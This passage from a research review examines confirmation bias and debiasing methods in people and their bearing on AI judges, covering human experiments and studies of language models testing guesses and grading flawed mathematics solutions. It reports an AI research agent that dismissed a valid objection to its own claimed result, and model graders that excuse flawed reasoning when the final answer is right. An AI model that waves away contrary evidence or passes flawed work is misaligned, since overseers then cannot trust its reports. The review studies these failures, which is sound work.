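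Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments are helpful reminders and don't distract reviewers from other bugs. The data support the first claim better than the second. In both programs, reviewers who saw a comment about one kind of bug found the other kind less often. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the groups were small. In the first program, the odds of finding the unmentioned bug were 0.43 times as high with the comment (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 2.00), so the comment could have greatly reduced detection, had no effect or even increased it. The researchers argue that a larger sample would have revealed at most a trivial effect, but a drop from 82% to 67% would not be trivial if it were real.

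Even so, the comment helped overall in the first program. If the measured rates are right, reviewers who saw it found an average of 1.29 of the two remaining bugs, compared with 0.94 for those who didn't. In the second program the averages were 1.05 and 0.96. A large gain on the named bug can outweigh a small loss on unmentioned ones, but this depends on how many other kinds of bug the code contains. The code here had only one other kind, whereas a real program or a long answer could have many.

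The comments were also always true, so reviewers were right to believe them and the experiment couldn't measure over-confirmation. Measuring it would require comments about bugs that don't exist, which researchers have since tried with AI code reviewers.

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, studied the effect of a broader suspicion. They asked 150 developers to review 160 lines of website registration code that had two security flaws. The code could write private user data into an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. One group received no special instructions, and a second was told to look for security problems. The other two groups were told the same and given a checklist, one with 22 security questions and the other with seven chosen to suit the code. Both checklists included questions that pointed to the two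 flaws.

| Instructions | Found the data leak | Found the weak password protection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with 22 questions | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with 7 questions | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues found that a single instruction to think about security made a very large difference, and that checklists added no effect they could distinguish from chance. Several reviewers who did not get the instruction said they had focused on other things, such as the structure of the code. Naming a general kind of flaw may therefore be enough to direct a competent reviewer, without a list of specific flaws. This is encouraging for evaluators, because a broad category is easier to guess correctly than a specific flaw.

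Braz and colleagues had removed other problems from the code as far as they could, so their experiment can't show whether reviewers who looked for security flaws overlooked ordinary bugs. They also don't report false alarms, though a reviewer who expects security problems might well object to safe code.

Some reviewers looked in the right place and still missed the flaw. One reviewer with a checklist noticed that the code used MD5 but didn't know MD5 was insecure, and wrote afterwards, "I estimated during the review that it was a good choice." An evaluator that guesses the right flaw can also miss it if it doesn't know enough to recognize the flaw.

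## Trials of methods that reduce the bias in people

Years of practice don't reliably protect professionals from either error, so researchers have tried to reduce the bias. The easiest way is to add one instruction to the task.

### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared two instructions meant to reduce bias. They ran two experiments with 150 participants. The first reused the death penalty studies that had divided supporters and opponents in 1979. *How to overcome bias* (Stafford, 2017) gives the wording of both instructions. One group was told to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", like a judge or juror weighing all the evidence. The other group was told to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

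The people who tried to be fair were as biased as those in the original experiment, but those who imagined the opposite result no longer rated the studies that agreed with them more highly. Most people presumably think they are already fair, whereas the instruction to imagine the opposite result gave them a specific task. They had to keep the study's method fixed, reverse its result and see whether their opinion of the study changed.

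In the other experiment, people tested an impression of someone's personality, which is closer to an evaluator's task. Telling them to consider the opposite again corrected the bias more than appealing to fairness did. Lord and colleagues also found that materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable could replace the instruction.

The same question would have exposed the Apollo judge's mistake about the landing date, but it would not have led the judge to check the splashdown.

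The method also reduces anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts who listed arguments against a suggested value moved less towards it. In a second study, the effects of the anchor and the counterarguments were additive, which suggests that the counterarguments offset the anchor's effect without removing it.

### Listing reasons against a guess

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) measured how much contrary reasons reduce overconfidence. They asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. People chose an answer and stated the probability that it was right. Overconfidence is the average stated probability minus the share of answers that were right.

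In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions in the usual way. For ten more, they first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each answer, and rated the strength of each reason. In a second experiment, 200 people chose an answer first and then gave only one or two reasons.

| What people wrote down | Overconfidence without reasons | Overconfidence with reasons |
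|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both answers | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| One reason supporting their answer | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |
| One reason against their answer | 7.4 points | 5.2 points |
| One reason of each kind | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |

Writing a supporting reason made almost no difference, probably because people were already thinking of one. This result also suggests that effort alone doesn't help. Writing a single contrary reason significantly improved calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match the share of right answers. Overconfidence also fell by 2.2 points, but that fall was not significant by itself.

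Asking people for one supporting and one contrary reason had no significant effect, though it should have worked at least as well as asking for a contrary reason alone. Koriat and colleagues noticed that the contrary reasons in this group were often secondary to the supporting ones, for example only qualifying them. They had another 44 people give a reason for each possible answer before choosing, and this didn't help either. A prompt that asks an AI judge for "evidence for and against" each suspected flaw might get the same token objections. Asking only for evidence against the flaw would be closer to the version that worked.

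People found it hard to argue against themselves. Koriat and colleagues dropped 11 of the 66 people in the contrary-reason group because they mostly wrote reasons supporting their own answers, though the improvement remained significant with those people included.

The method also seems to lower confidence in general more than it helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. In the first experiment, the probabilities people stated rose with the strength of the reasons for their chosen answer (a correlation of 0.66) but had no relation to the strength of the reasons against it. A measure of how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.009 to 0.018, but the change wasn't statistically significant. An evaluator that lowers its confidence in all its guesses equally will accept fewer false flaws but also fewer real ones.

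The method also does not work everywhere. When researchers asked lawyers to list reasons why they might not achieve their goals in a case, the lawyers' predictions were no better calibrated.

### Explaining another possibility

Explaining why something might be true makes people more confident that it is. In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) tested whether a second explanation undoes this effect. They gave students information about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, balanced to show no link between taking risks and doing the job well. Students who then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters estimated the correlation at 0.65, those who explained why they might make worse ones estimated −0.17, and those who explained nothing estimated 0.32.

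Other students explained one relationship and then a different one. Their estimates averaged between 0.26 and 0.33, regardless of which two they explained or in what order. A second explanation of why there might be no relationship worked as well as one for the opposite relationship.

In another experiment, people explained why one team might win a game and then explained a bigger or smaller win by the same team. Their predictions returned to normal, though they still remembered more facts in that team's favour. Hirt and Markman interpret this to mean that a second explanation makes people realize the outcome is less predictable than they had thought, and they then start to imagine other outcomes.

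Their third experiment tested this with 115 baseball fans, who estimated the chance that the Montreal Expos would win a division of seven teams.

| What the fans explained first | Estimated chance of an Expos win |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team they chose | 45% |
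| An Expos win, then a Marlins win | 64% |

The alternative has to be plausible. Explaining how the Marlins might win hardly reduced the bias, because they were a new team that nobody expected to win. Fans who explained a plausible alternative also ranked the Philadelphia Phillies higher, though most of them had not been asked about the Phillies. The Phillies were leading the division at the time, and the fans who explained only an Expos win had evidently neglected them.

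This is one of the few signs that a debiasing method can make people think of something that neither they nor the experimenter had named. But the second explanation only undid the effect of the first. Fans who explained nothing also gave the Expos about 46% and ranked the Phillies highly. An evaluator might do equally well by not arguing for a guess in the first place, which would also save a step.

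### When more alternatives make things worse

Asking people to list many alternatives can increase hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that its outcome was more predictable than it was. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) asked people to list either two or ten ways in which an event might have turned out differently. People who listed two showed no significant hindsight bias, but listing ten consistently increased it.

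Thinking of ten alternatives felt difficult, and Sanna and colleagues suggest that people took the difficulty as a sign that the event was unlikely to have turned out differently. A follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, supports this explanation. People listed 4 or 12 ways in which a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election might have ended differently. Listing 12 increased the bias, except among people who blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge, for whom the trend was reversed.

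This does not conflict with the success of Koriat and colleagues, who asked for all possible reasons, because their participants could stop when they ran out and wrote only about three per question. A quota forces people to keep going after they run out of good ideas.

A language model can write ten alternatives without apparent difficulty, so the feeling of difficulty may not affect it. It could still fail as the Marlins condition did. If most of the alternatives are far-fetched, the model might conclude that its original guess has no serious rival.

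### Two rules to find instead of one

The methods described so far ask people to doubt their guesses. Ryan Tweney and colleagues found in 1980 that telling people to try to disprove their guesses in Wason's number task changed which sets of numbers they tested but didn't make them more successful. Describing the same task differently worked much better.

In the DAX/MED version of Wason's task, every set of three numbers is either a "DAX" or a "MED", and people have to discover the rule for each. The experimenter tells them that 2, 4, 6 is a DAX. DAX sets are those in increasing order, as in Wason's original, and MED sets are all the others. The experimenter answers "DAX" or "MED" where Wason answered yes or no, so each answer gives people the same information. About 60% of people find the rule at their first attempt, compared with about 20% in the original.

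Psychologists have proposed several explanations:

- **More evidence.** People who need two rules may simply test more sets before they announce anything.
- **Complementary goals.** Someone who guesses that MED means "decreasing numbers" will naturally try 6, 4, 2. This is a positive test of the guess about MED but a negative test of the guess about DAX, so people run negative tests without having to think negatively.
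- **Friendlier labels.** "MED" may feel like useful information where "no" feels like a failure.
- **More varied tests.** Looking for a second rule may lead people to try very different sets, which are more likely to expose a guess that is too narrow.
- **A useful contrast.** A set such as 6, 4, 2 differs from 2, 4, 6 mainly in its order, so finding that it is a MED draws attention to the property that matters.

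Maggie Gale and Linden Ball tested some of these explanations in 2009 by varying how closely the two rules complemented each other. People didn't need perfectly complementary rules to succeed, which counts against the strict form of the second explanation. Those who succeeded tended to run more varied tests, and the experiment gave some support to the idea of a useful contrast. Gale and Ball's earlier work had given little support to the explanation based on labels.

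Erika Branchini and colleagues encouraged varied tests more directly, by training people to think in opposites, and found that this improved performance on Wason's task. In the version that Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted for language models in *Failing to Falsify*, the tester picks one property of the last set and builds a new set with the opposite property. After 2, 4, 6, the tester might reverse the order (6, 4, 2) or use odd numbers (3, 5, 7).

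Both methods can reveal what a guess leaves out. Testers told to think in opposites start from the properties of the example, so they can find one that their guess did not include. An evaluator could similarly sort every claim in an answer into "correct" or "wrong" and give evidence either way. The Apollo judge would then have to look up the splashdown date before marking it "correct".

The comparison is limited because people in Wason's task get a truthful answer after every test and have only one thing to discover. An evaluator has to find its own evidence, and it might fill the "correct" pile carelessly.

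### Procedures for analysts, examiners and doctors

Intelligence agencies teach a fixed procedure based on the same ideas, called the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists the possible explanations of an event and the relevant evidence, then fills in a grid showing whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. Evidence that fits every explanation doesn't help the analyst choose between them. The analyst then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most evidence for it.

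In theory, this method corrects the Apollo judge's mistake. A grid comparing the explanations "the landing date is wrong" and "the landing date is right" would show that pages about 21 July fit both.

In 2019, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to work with or without the procedure on a problem whose correct probabilities could be calculated. The analysts who used the procedure didn't follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate. In a separate controlled test published the same year, Martha Whitesmith found no significant reduction in confirmation bias.

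One possible reason is that the grid records only whether a fact is consistent with an explanation, not how much more likely the fact is under that explanation than under another. Analysts also fill in the grid themselves, so one who already favours an explanation can misread the evidence in every cell. And if nobody lists the true explanation, the analyst can only choose among false ones.

Some forensic laboratories use sequential unmasking, in which examiners write down the features of the crime-scene mark before they see the suspect's print. In some versions, examiners may revise these notes later but must document every change. This leaves a record of any detail they noticed only after seeing the suspect's print, which guards against errors like the one in the Mayfield case.

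The support for sequential unmasking comes mostly from experiments in which case information changed examiners' conclusions, not from trials that compared error rates with and without the procedure. The procedure would also be harder to apply to a hypothesis-first evaluator, because the evaluator forms its own guess as it reads, and nobody can withhold that guess the way a laboratory can withhold a detective's suspicion. Developers could have the evaluator record and check the claims in each part of an answer before it names any suspected flaw, but it would then no longer be guessing first.

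Doctors can use structured reflection to check a diagnosis they have formed themselves. The doctor writes down the first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, those that contradict it, and those that would be expected if it were right but are missing. The doctor then names other possible diagnoses, does the same for each, and makes a final choice.

Sílvia Mamede and colleagues tested structured reflection in 2010 with 36 trainee doctors. The second-year trainees made more mistakes on cases that resembled diseases they had recently seen, and their accuracy improved when they used the method to reconsider those cases. Other experiments suggest that it helps mainly with difficult cases. It can't supply missing medical knowledge, so a doctor who has never heard of the right disease won't list it as a possible diagnosis.

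An evaluator would benefit from also listing missing findings. Doing so might have prompted the Apollo judge to look up the time of the landing.

### Training that lasts beyond the classroom

An instruction works only if someone remembers to give it. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested whether a single training session could reduce bias for longer, and found medium to large effects in two longitudinal experiments. In one form of the training, participants played a video game as an amateur detective searching for a missing neighbour. After each episode, experts explained the biases, and players got personal feedback and practice problems.

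In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) then tested whether the game affected a decision that students had no reason to connect with it. Business students in Paris played it for 80 to 100 minutes, either before or after an ordinary class in which they analysed a case about a racing team and chose whether to race or withdraw. The rewards favoured racing, but the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold. To see this, students had to compare a graph of races with engine failures to a graph of races without any.

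Among 290 students, 72.2% of the untrained and 58.8% of the trained wrongly chose to race. Training made students about 19% less likely to make this mistake, though most trained students still made it. Students who had played more than 40 days earlier also did better than the untrained students. They chose to race slightly more often (63.2%) than those who had played within 11 days (56.8%), but that difference could be chance.

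The students had picked their own training dates, so more careful people might have trained earlier. Sellier and colleagues allowed for this by comparing students who trained within three days before or after doing the case. Among them, 48.0% of those already trained chose to race, compared with 72.7% of those not yet trained. This makes self-selection a less likely explanation, but random assignment would have been better.

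In their written reasons, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing, an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07. They gave slightly more arguments against it, 1.23 compared with 1.08, but that difference could easily be chance. They also paid no more attention to temperature, the factor that should have decided the matter. The training apparently made racing less convincing without making students more likely to find the evidence they had overlooked. This is uncertain because students wrote their reasons after deciding and may have chosen ones that fitted the decision.

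### Which error each method addresses

| Method | Effect on belief in a guess | Effect on the search for what nobody guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Considering the opposite | Less biased reading of evidence | Not measured |
| Listing contrary reasons | Less overconfidence | Not measured |
| Explaining a plausible alternative | Removes the confidence that explaining the guess added | People reconsider an obvious rival they had neglected |
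| Looking for two rules | Fewer wrong rules announced | More varied tests |
| Thinking in opposites | Better performance on Wason's task | Leads people to vary properties outside the guess |
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | Mixed or no effect | Limited to the explanations listed |
| Sequential unmasking | Keeps outside suspicions away at first | Requires a full first look, with little direct testing |
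| Structured reflection | Better diagnoses after a misleading first impression | Asks for other diagnoses, but only ones the doctor knows |
| Training by video game | Fewer arguments for the favoured option | No clear increase in contrary arguments |

Most of these methods weaken belief in a guess, which helps against over-confirmation but does little about missed flaws. With three guesses per answer, the invented evaluator from the coverage table caught 66% of flaws and wrongly rejected 27% of sound answers. If a debiasing method halved the evaluator's chance of confirming a false guess, from 10% to 5%, the evaluator would reject only 14% of sound answers but catch no more flaws.

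The evaluator could even catch fewer flaws if the method also made it doubt its correct guesses. If it confirmed 80% of them instead of 90%, it would catch only 59% of all flaws. The trials on people are little help in estimating this loss, because they mostly measured confidence or bias towards an option, not how often people gave up a correct suspicion.

Suppose the same evaluator kept its original habits but also searched the rest of the answer, raising its chance of catching a flaw it hadn't guessed from 20% to 50%. It would then catch 76% of flaws. Of the methods tested on people, looking for two rules and thinking in opposites come closest to producing that kind of search. The evidence for both comes from a puzzle about three numbers.

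## Experiments in which language models test their own guesses

Looking for two rules and thinking in opposites both helped people with Wason's number puzzle, and researchers have now tried both on language models. In these experiments, the models form their own guesses, as a hypothesis-first evaluator does, and then decide how to test them.

### Guessing a rule about three numbers

Jhaveri and colleagues began each game with three numbers that fitted a hidden rule, such as −77, 75, −47. On each of 45 turns, the model stated its guess, tested three new numbers and learned whether they fitted. Wason told his students when an announced rule was wrong, but these models got no reply to their guesses and could discover a mistake only through their tests.

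Every starting set fitted four rules, and each of the four was the hidden rule in a separate game. For example, the numbers −77, 75, −47 are all odd, mix positive and negative, have the largest number in the middle and include a multiple of 3. Each model played 80 games. The paper counts eleven models, but it counts three Qwen3 models twice, once with thinking mode and once without. In thinking mode, a model writes out long reasoning before it replies.

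The researchers measured confirmation bias with Wason's ratio of incompatible (negative) tests to compatible (positive) ones. A language model turned each guess into a small program that classified the tests, and the results matched a person's in 197 of 200 cases. A ratio of 0.25 means one incompatible test for every four compatible ones, which is about what Wason found for his unsuccessful students.

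With ordinary instructions, all eleven models had ratios below 1, from 0.14 to 0.72, meaning they preferred positive tests. They found the rule in 6% to 73% of games, and models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often. GPT-4o found it in nine games, each time with its first guess, before it had tested anything. When its first guess was wrong, its 45 tests per game never led it to the rule.

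The ratio is an imperfect measure of bias because, as Klayman and Ha showed, a positive test can refute a guess. Bertolazzi and colleagues criticize the experiment for not recording how each guess related to the hidden rule. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the general point but say their hidden rules are mostly broad, which makes negative tests more useful.

### Two prompts borrowed from psychology

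The dual-goal prompt required a "DAX" rule and a "MED" rule on every turn, as in the human version of the task. The think-in-opposites prompt instructed the model to reverse a feature of the example and explained that the feature is probably irrelevant if the new numbers still fit.

According to the paper's summary, such instructions raised average success from 42% to 56%. Those figures match the averages for the six models in thinking mode. Across all eleven models, average success rose from about 32% to 39%.

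| Average success | Ordinary prompt | Dual-goal | Think-in-opposites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models with thinking mode | 42% | 57% | 55% |
| Five models without it | 19% | 13% | 25% |

Models without thinking mode did worse with the dual-goal prompt. Qwen3-32B's success rate dropped from 33% to 10%, and all its remaining successes were first guesses. Perhaps a model that has to answer at once can write down two rules but can't work out what each implies for the other.

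Even in thinking mode, success didn't depend only on running more negative tests. With the opposites prompt, QwQ-32B's success rate rose from 50% to 59%, while its ratio barely changed (0.36 and 0.37). Some of the gain may therefore have come from the advice on reading results.

The prompts' effects also varied with the kind of rule. The dual-goal prompt raised QwQ-32B from 1 success to 11 on the 15 games about positive and negative signs, while the opposites prompt raised it to only 4. On the 15 games about odd and even numbers, the dual-goal prompt lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro from 13 successes to 8. The samples are small, but a developer who gave an AI judge such a prompt would need to check its effect on each kind of flaw separately.

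Jhaveri and colleagues also showed three Qwen3 models a list of possible rules and told them that all the rules were equally likely. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen3-32B had a ratio of 1.00, compared with 0.14 in the main experiment. The comparison is rough because these games were much shorter, but seeing the alternatives may have led the model to test cases outside its guess. The opposites prompt doubled the ratio to about 2, but success rose only from 77% to 79%.

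### Training the habit into a model

A prompt works only when it is included, so the researchers also tried training. They recorded games played with the opposites prompt, swapped in the ordinary prompt, and trained models to produce the same tests. On new rules, the trained Qwen3-32B succeeded in 64% of games without any special instruction, up from 41%.

The trained models were then tested on the Blicket test, a task from developmental psychology. Some objects in a room can switch on a machine when placed on it, and the model has to find out which ones do and whether the machine needs at least one of them, all of them or exactly one. Training on the number game raised Qwen3-32B's score from 57% to 77%, but an untrained copy with an opposites prompt scored higher, at 86%. The smaller Qwen3-8B hardly improved with training, going from 32% to 34%.

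The last test used competition mathematics. Whenever a model got a problem wrong, the researchers told it so and let it try again, up to five times. The trained Qwen3-8B eventually solved 60% of one set, up from 33% before training, and 40% of a harder set, up from 30%. The gains for Qwen3-32B were small enough to be due to chance, perhaps because it already solved most of the easier set.

The training clearly carried over to the Blicket test only in the larger model and to mathematics only in the smaller one. The researchers didn't run the mathematics test on a model trained on ordinary number games, so practice at long exchanges with feedback might explain some of the gain. The model was also told that its answer was wrong before it reconsidered, whereas nobody tells a judge that it has just accepted a false guess.

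### Guesses that start too narrow

Bertolazzi and colleagues used words instead of numbers. One game began with "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", and the hidden property was "animal". All three are vertebrates, so a model is likely to guess something like "vertebrates", and every vertebrate it proposes will fit the hidden property. It has to try an animal that isn't a vertebrate, such as an ant, to find out that the property is broader. Models had 20 turns and could submit an answer at any point and continue if it was wrong.

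GPT-5.2-Chat won 75 of its 100 games, the most of the twelve models. Models that ran a larger share of positive tests won less often, with a rank correlation of −0.78, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. The same pattern appeared within single models. About 20% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive in the games it won, compared with 50% in the games it lost.

The design produces much of this correlation, because a positive test can't refute a guess that is too narrow. Eleven of the twelve models had a guess that was too narrow in more than half of all test turns. The result therefore applies mainly to missed flaws and is little evidence of how models handle guesses that are too broad.

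Poor guesses also contributed to the failures. In 92% of the games GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it had at some point guessed a property of the words themselves, such as their first letter. Results also depended on the answer. GPT-5.2-Chat won every game in which the answer was "animal", but most models won no more than 30% of games in which the answer was "artifact", a category that includes both guitars and warships. Telling an evaluator to test its guesses more rigorously won't help much if it is guessing the wrong kind of flaw.

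Llama-4-Maverick made almost seven final guesses per game, evidently using the reply "incorrect" to test its guesses. A judge without an answer key can't use that strategy.

### Does reasoning reduce the bias?

The results of the two experiments seem to conflict on this point. In the word game, 24% to 39% of the stronger reasoning models' tests were positive, compared with 66% to 82% for models that answer without long reasoning. But the models came from different companies, so they also differed in size and training. Reasoning alone also didn't ensure a high win rate, since two small reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, won only 12% and 21% of their games, a lower share than any model without long reasoning.

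Jhaveri and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by switching thinking mode on and off in the same model. Their introduction associates longer reasoning with less bias, but in this comparison thinking mode lowered the share of negative tests while raising success:

| Model | Negative tests, thinking off | Negative tests, thinking on | Success, thinking off | Success, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
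| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 13% | 6% | 21% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42% | 16% | 23% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 12% | 33% | 41% |

Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers classified the tests. Jhaveri and colleagues' program checks only whether the tested numbers fit the guess. If a model guesses "all prime" and carelessly tests 9, 11, 13, the program counts this as a negative test even though the model didn't mean to challenge its guess. A model that doesn't reason before replying probably makes more slips like this. Bertolazzi and colleagues instead classified each test by what the model seemed to intend, but they used a second copy of the same model to do this, so a weak model's tests were also classified by a weak model.

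Thinking mode seems to help models learn more from each test. Without it, Qwen3-32B guessed the rule immediately in 18 of 80 games and found it later in 8 more. With thinking on, it guessed the rule immediately in 12 games and found it later in 21 more, even though it ran a smaller share of negative tests.

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) examines how models read evidence they did not choose. A model reads general rules about invented things, answers whether a conclusion follows, and then receives new facts one at a time. In 17 of 19 combinations of model and task, accuracy was significantly lower when a new fact overturned the model's previous answer than when it supported that answer. Thinking mode brought this gap close to zero in Qwen3-32B, which fits the idea that reasoning improves how a model reads evidence more than how it looks for it.

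The gap may not be confirmation bias in the strict sense. A model that always repeated its last answer would be right whenever the facts supported that answer and wrong whenever they overturned it, so it would show the largest possible gap without weighing any evidence. An evaluator that did this would still confirm too many of its guesses.

Several of the models correctly said that a new fact weakened the conclusion and then kept the conclusion anyway. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a similar case in an AI research agent. The agent announced that it had refuted a hypothesis because no model had exceeded 85% accuracy on artificial data the agent had made. It then asked whether this data might be harder than real data, called that plausible, and dismissed the objection with three irrelevant arguments, even though an earlier version of the data had allowed 100% accuracy.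 A judge prompted to raise objections to its guess could likewise dismiss them and keep the guess.

### Expectations that form before the reasoning

A model may also favour an answer before it has written anything. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured this in three small models answering multiple-choice questions. They recorded the probability each model gave to each option before it reasoned, then had it reason and answer. They measured the strength of the model's initial belief by the entropy of those probabilities, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when the options are equally likely.

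The main analysis covered one model answering common-sense questions. When the model's initial belief was stronger, it reasoned more briefly, gave fewer arguments against the other options and more often concluded in favour of its initial choice. This is only a correlation, and easy questions may need less explanation.

In a second test, Wan and colleagues separated the reasoning from the belief by giving one model reasoning that another model had written to support a different answer. Models with weak beliefs adopted that answer in 57% to 83% of cases, and models with strong beliefs in 38% to 51%. Some of this resistance may have been justified, because the researchers did not measure whether the reasoning was right.

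If judges behave similarly, a judge that is not instructed to guess may still lean towards a verdict when it reads an answer, and its written analysis may then defend that verdict. This complicates experiments that compare an evaluator with and without a guessing step, because both versions may be guessing.

Expectations can also form partway through a search. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave ten models a search tool and questions about fictional worlds. The first page of results always contained one document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer, and the researchers changed only the order of the two. When the misleading document came first, nine of the models gave the wrong answer it supported more often, by 8 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, order had no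 detectable effect on nine of the ten.

When the misleading document came first, Claude Opus 5 also opened the correct document in 58 trials and never gave the wrong answer in those. It gave the wrong answer in 43% of the trials in which it didn't open the correct document. MiniMax M2.5 opened the correct document in 181 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 66% of them. Requiring a judge to open contrary evidence might therefore fix Claude Opus 5's errors but not MiniMax M2.5's.

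### Right answers with flawed reasoning

Grading is closer to an AI judge's work than any of these games. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, collected 1,001 solutions to mathematics problems that end in the right answer but contain flawed reasoning. They call the dataset VAIR, for "valid answer, invalid reasoning". There are four kinds of flaw:

- **Missing premise.** The problem no longer contains a fact that the solution uses.
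- **Shuffled steps.** The steps are all there but in a random order.
- **Missing step.** The solution skips an essential inference.
- **Circular reasoning.** The solution asserts the answer in impressive language without deriving it.

Models graded each solution from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw. Of the nine models tested, Claude Fable 5 noticed the flaw most often, 83.4% of the time, compared with 51.6% for GPT-5 and 25.2% for OpenAI's o1. All nine solved at least 94% of the problems themselves, and they caught at least 97% of flawed solutions when the final answer was also wrong.

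The researchers also tested 195 people, who noticed the flaw in 74.5% of the flawed solutions they graded and solved 80.8% of the problems they attempted. The comparison with the models somewhat favors people, because they saw only grade-school problems, while the models also graded competition problems and did worse on those. People also marked down 17% of the sound solutions, while no model marked down more than 10%, so people's detection rate partly reflects harsher grading.

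Missing steps were especially hard to spot, and people did little better than chance on them. In one example, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then states that he rode 25 miles between the stops, without showing the subtraction of 15. DeepSeek R1 noticed the omission but decided that the student had done the subtraction "internally", and gave full marks. Many teachers might do the same. The grading instructions warned against logical leaps, but none of their six examples showed a missing step, so some of these failures are disagreements about strictness.

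The circular solutions are less ambiguous. In one problem, a boy owns 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the student must find the number of trucks. The solution was that the answer must be 20 because of a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT 6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with an equation that wasn't in the solution.

### Solving first and excusing the flaws

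Sun, Yeo and colleagues think that models grading a solution often solve the problem themselves, see that the answer matches theirs, and then judge the steps leniently. To check this, they had another language model classify the graders' written reasoning. In a substantial share of cases, the grader solved the problem first. Graders also overlooked flaws or invented excuses for them when the answer was right, but rarely when it was wrong.

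The classifications are rough. They matched a human's labels in 73% to 75% of 100 checked cases, and for some commercial models the classifier received only a summary of the reasoning. The classifier's instructions also defined "independent solving" as solving the problem and then glossing over the student's steps. Because this definition includes the failure it is supposed to explain, the labels can't show that solving first causes that failure.

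The researchers also trained a probe on four models whose weights are public. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. This one estimated how likely it was that the model represented the reasoning as sound. For flawed solutions that GPT-oss-20B wrongly passed, the estimate started near 50% and climbed above 80% as the model wrote its evaluation. This resembles Rabin and Schrag's account of a belief growing stronger as someone misreads the evidence. But the researchers had trained the probe only on cases with correct verdicts, so it may have learned to predict the verdict instead of the soundness of the reasoning. Such a prediction would naturally become more certain just before the model gave its verdict.

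Activation patching gave more direct evidence of cause. The researchers took flawed solutions that a model had passed and worked in three steps:

1. They added one to the final answer, making it wrong, and ran the model on this altered solution.
2. They saved the activations at the position of the answer.
3. They ran the model on the original solution, replacing its activations at that position with the saved ones.

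The model then read the same flawed steps and printed answer, but internally processed the answer as if it were the wrong number. This changed the verdict from "correct" to "incorrect" in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. The right answer was evidently an important reason the models had accepted these solutions.

It is less clear that the right answer had hidden the flaws, because a grader should reject a solution with a wrong answer even if it notices nothing odd in the steps. In one of the researchers' examples, the patched model rejected a circular solution because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, and they counted this as a strict rejection. To show that a right answer makes a model overlook bad reasoning, they would need to count how often the patched model identified the original flaw. They could also test this by removing the final answer.

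### The opposite belief from a guessed flaw

The models in this study excuse real flaws because they confirm a belief that the solution is right. A hypothesis-first evaluator starts with a belief that something is wrong, and if it defends that belief in the same way, it will find fault with sound work. Naming a flaw first might help with the flawed solutions in the study, because a judge that suspects a missing step has a reason to look at the steps instead of just comparing answers.

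The dataset can't be used to test the reverse belief, that a solution contains an error. All of the wrong-answer solutions in the study also had flawed reasoning, and the scoring recorded only the grade, not whether the judge had found the real flaw. A test of the reverse belief would use solutions whose steps are all sound but whose final answer contains a copying mistake. A judge that solved the problem first would expect an error somewhere in the working. If it then reported errors in the sound steps, it would be confirming its own guess too readily.

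Process reward models can miss flaws in solutions with right answers, even though they score a solution one step at a time. Sun, Yeo and colleagues tested three of them, along with a model that scores whole solutions, and the four detected between 41.6% and 67.8% of the flawed solutions with right answers. The best, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, detected 93.8% of flawed solutions when the answer was also wrong, but only 49% of missing steps when the answer was right.

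The researchers suggest that the training labels may be partly responsible. Developers often label a step automatically by having a language model finish the solution many times from that point and counting how often it reaches the right answer. A strong model can repair a gap in the reasoning. If it continued Henry's solution from the 40 remaining miles, it could do the missing subtraction and still arrive at 25. The label would then indicate that the step can still lead to the right answer, and the reward model would learn to accept the gap. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by retraining a process reward model with labels that penalize such gaps.

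## Experiments in which an AI judge is handed a suspicion

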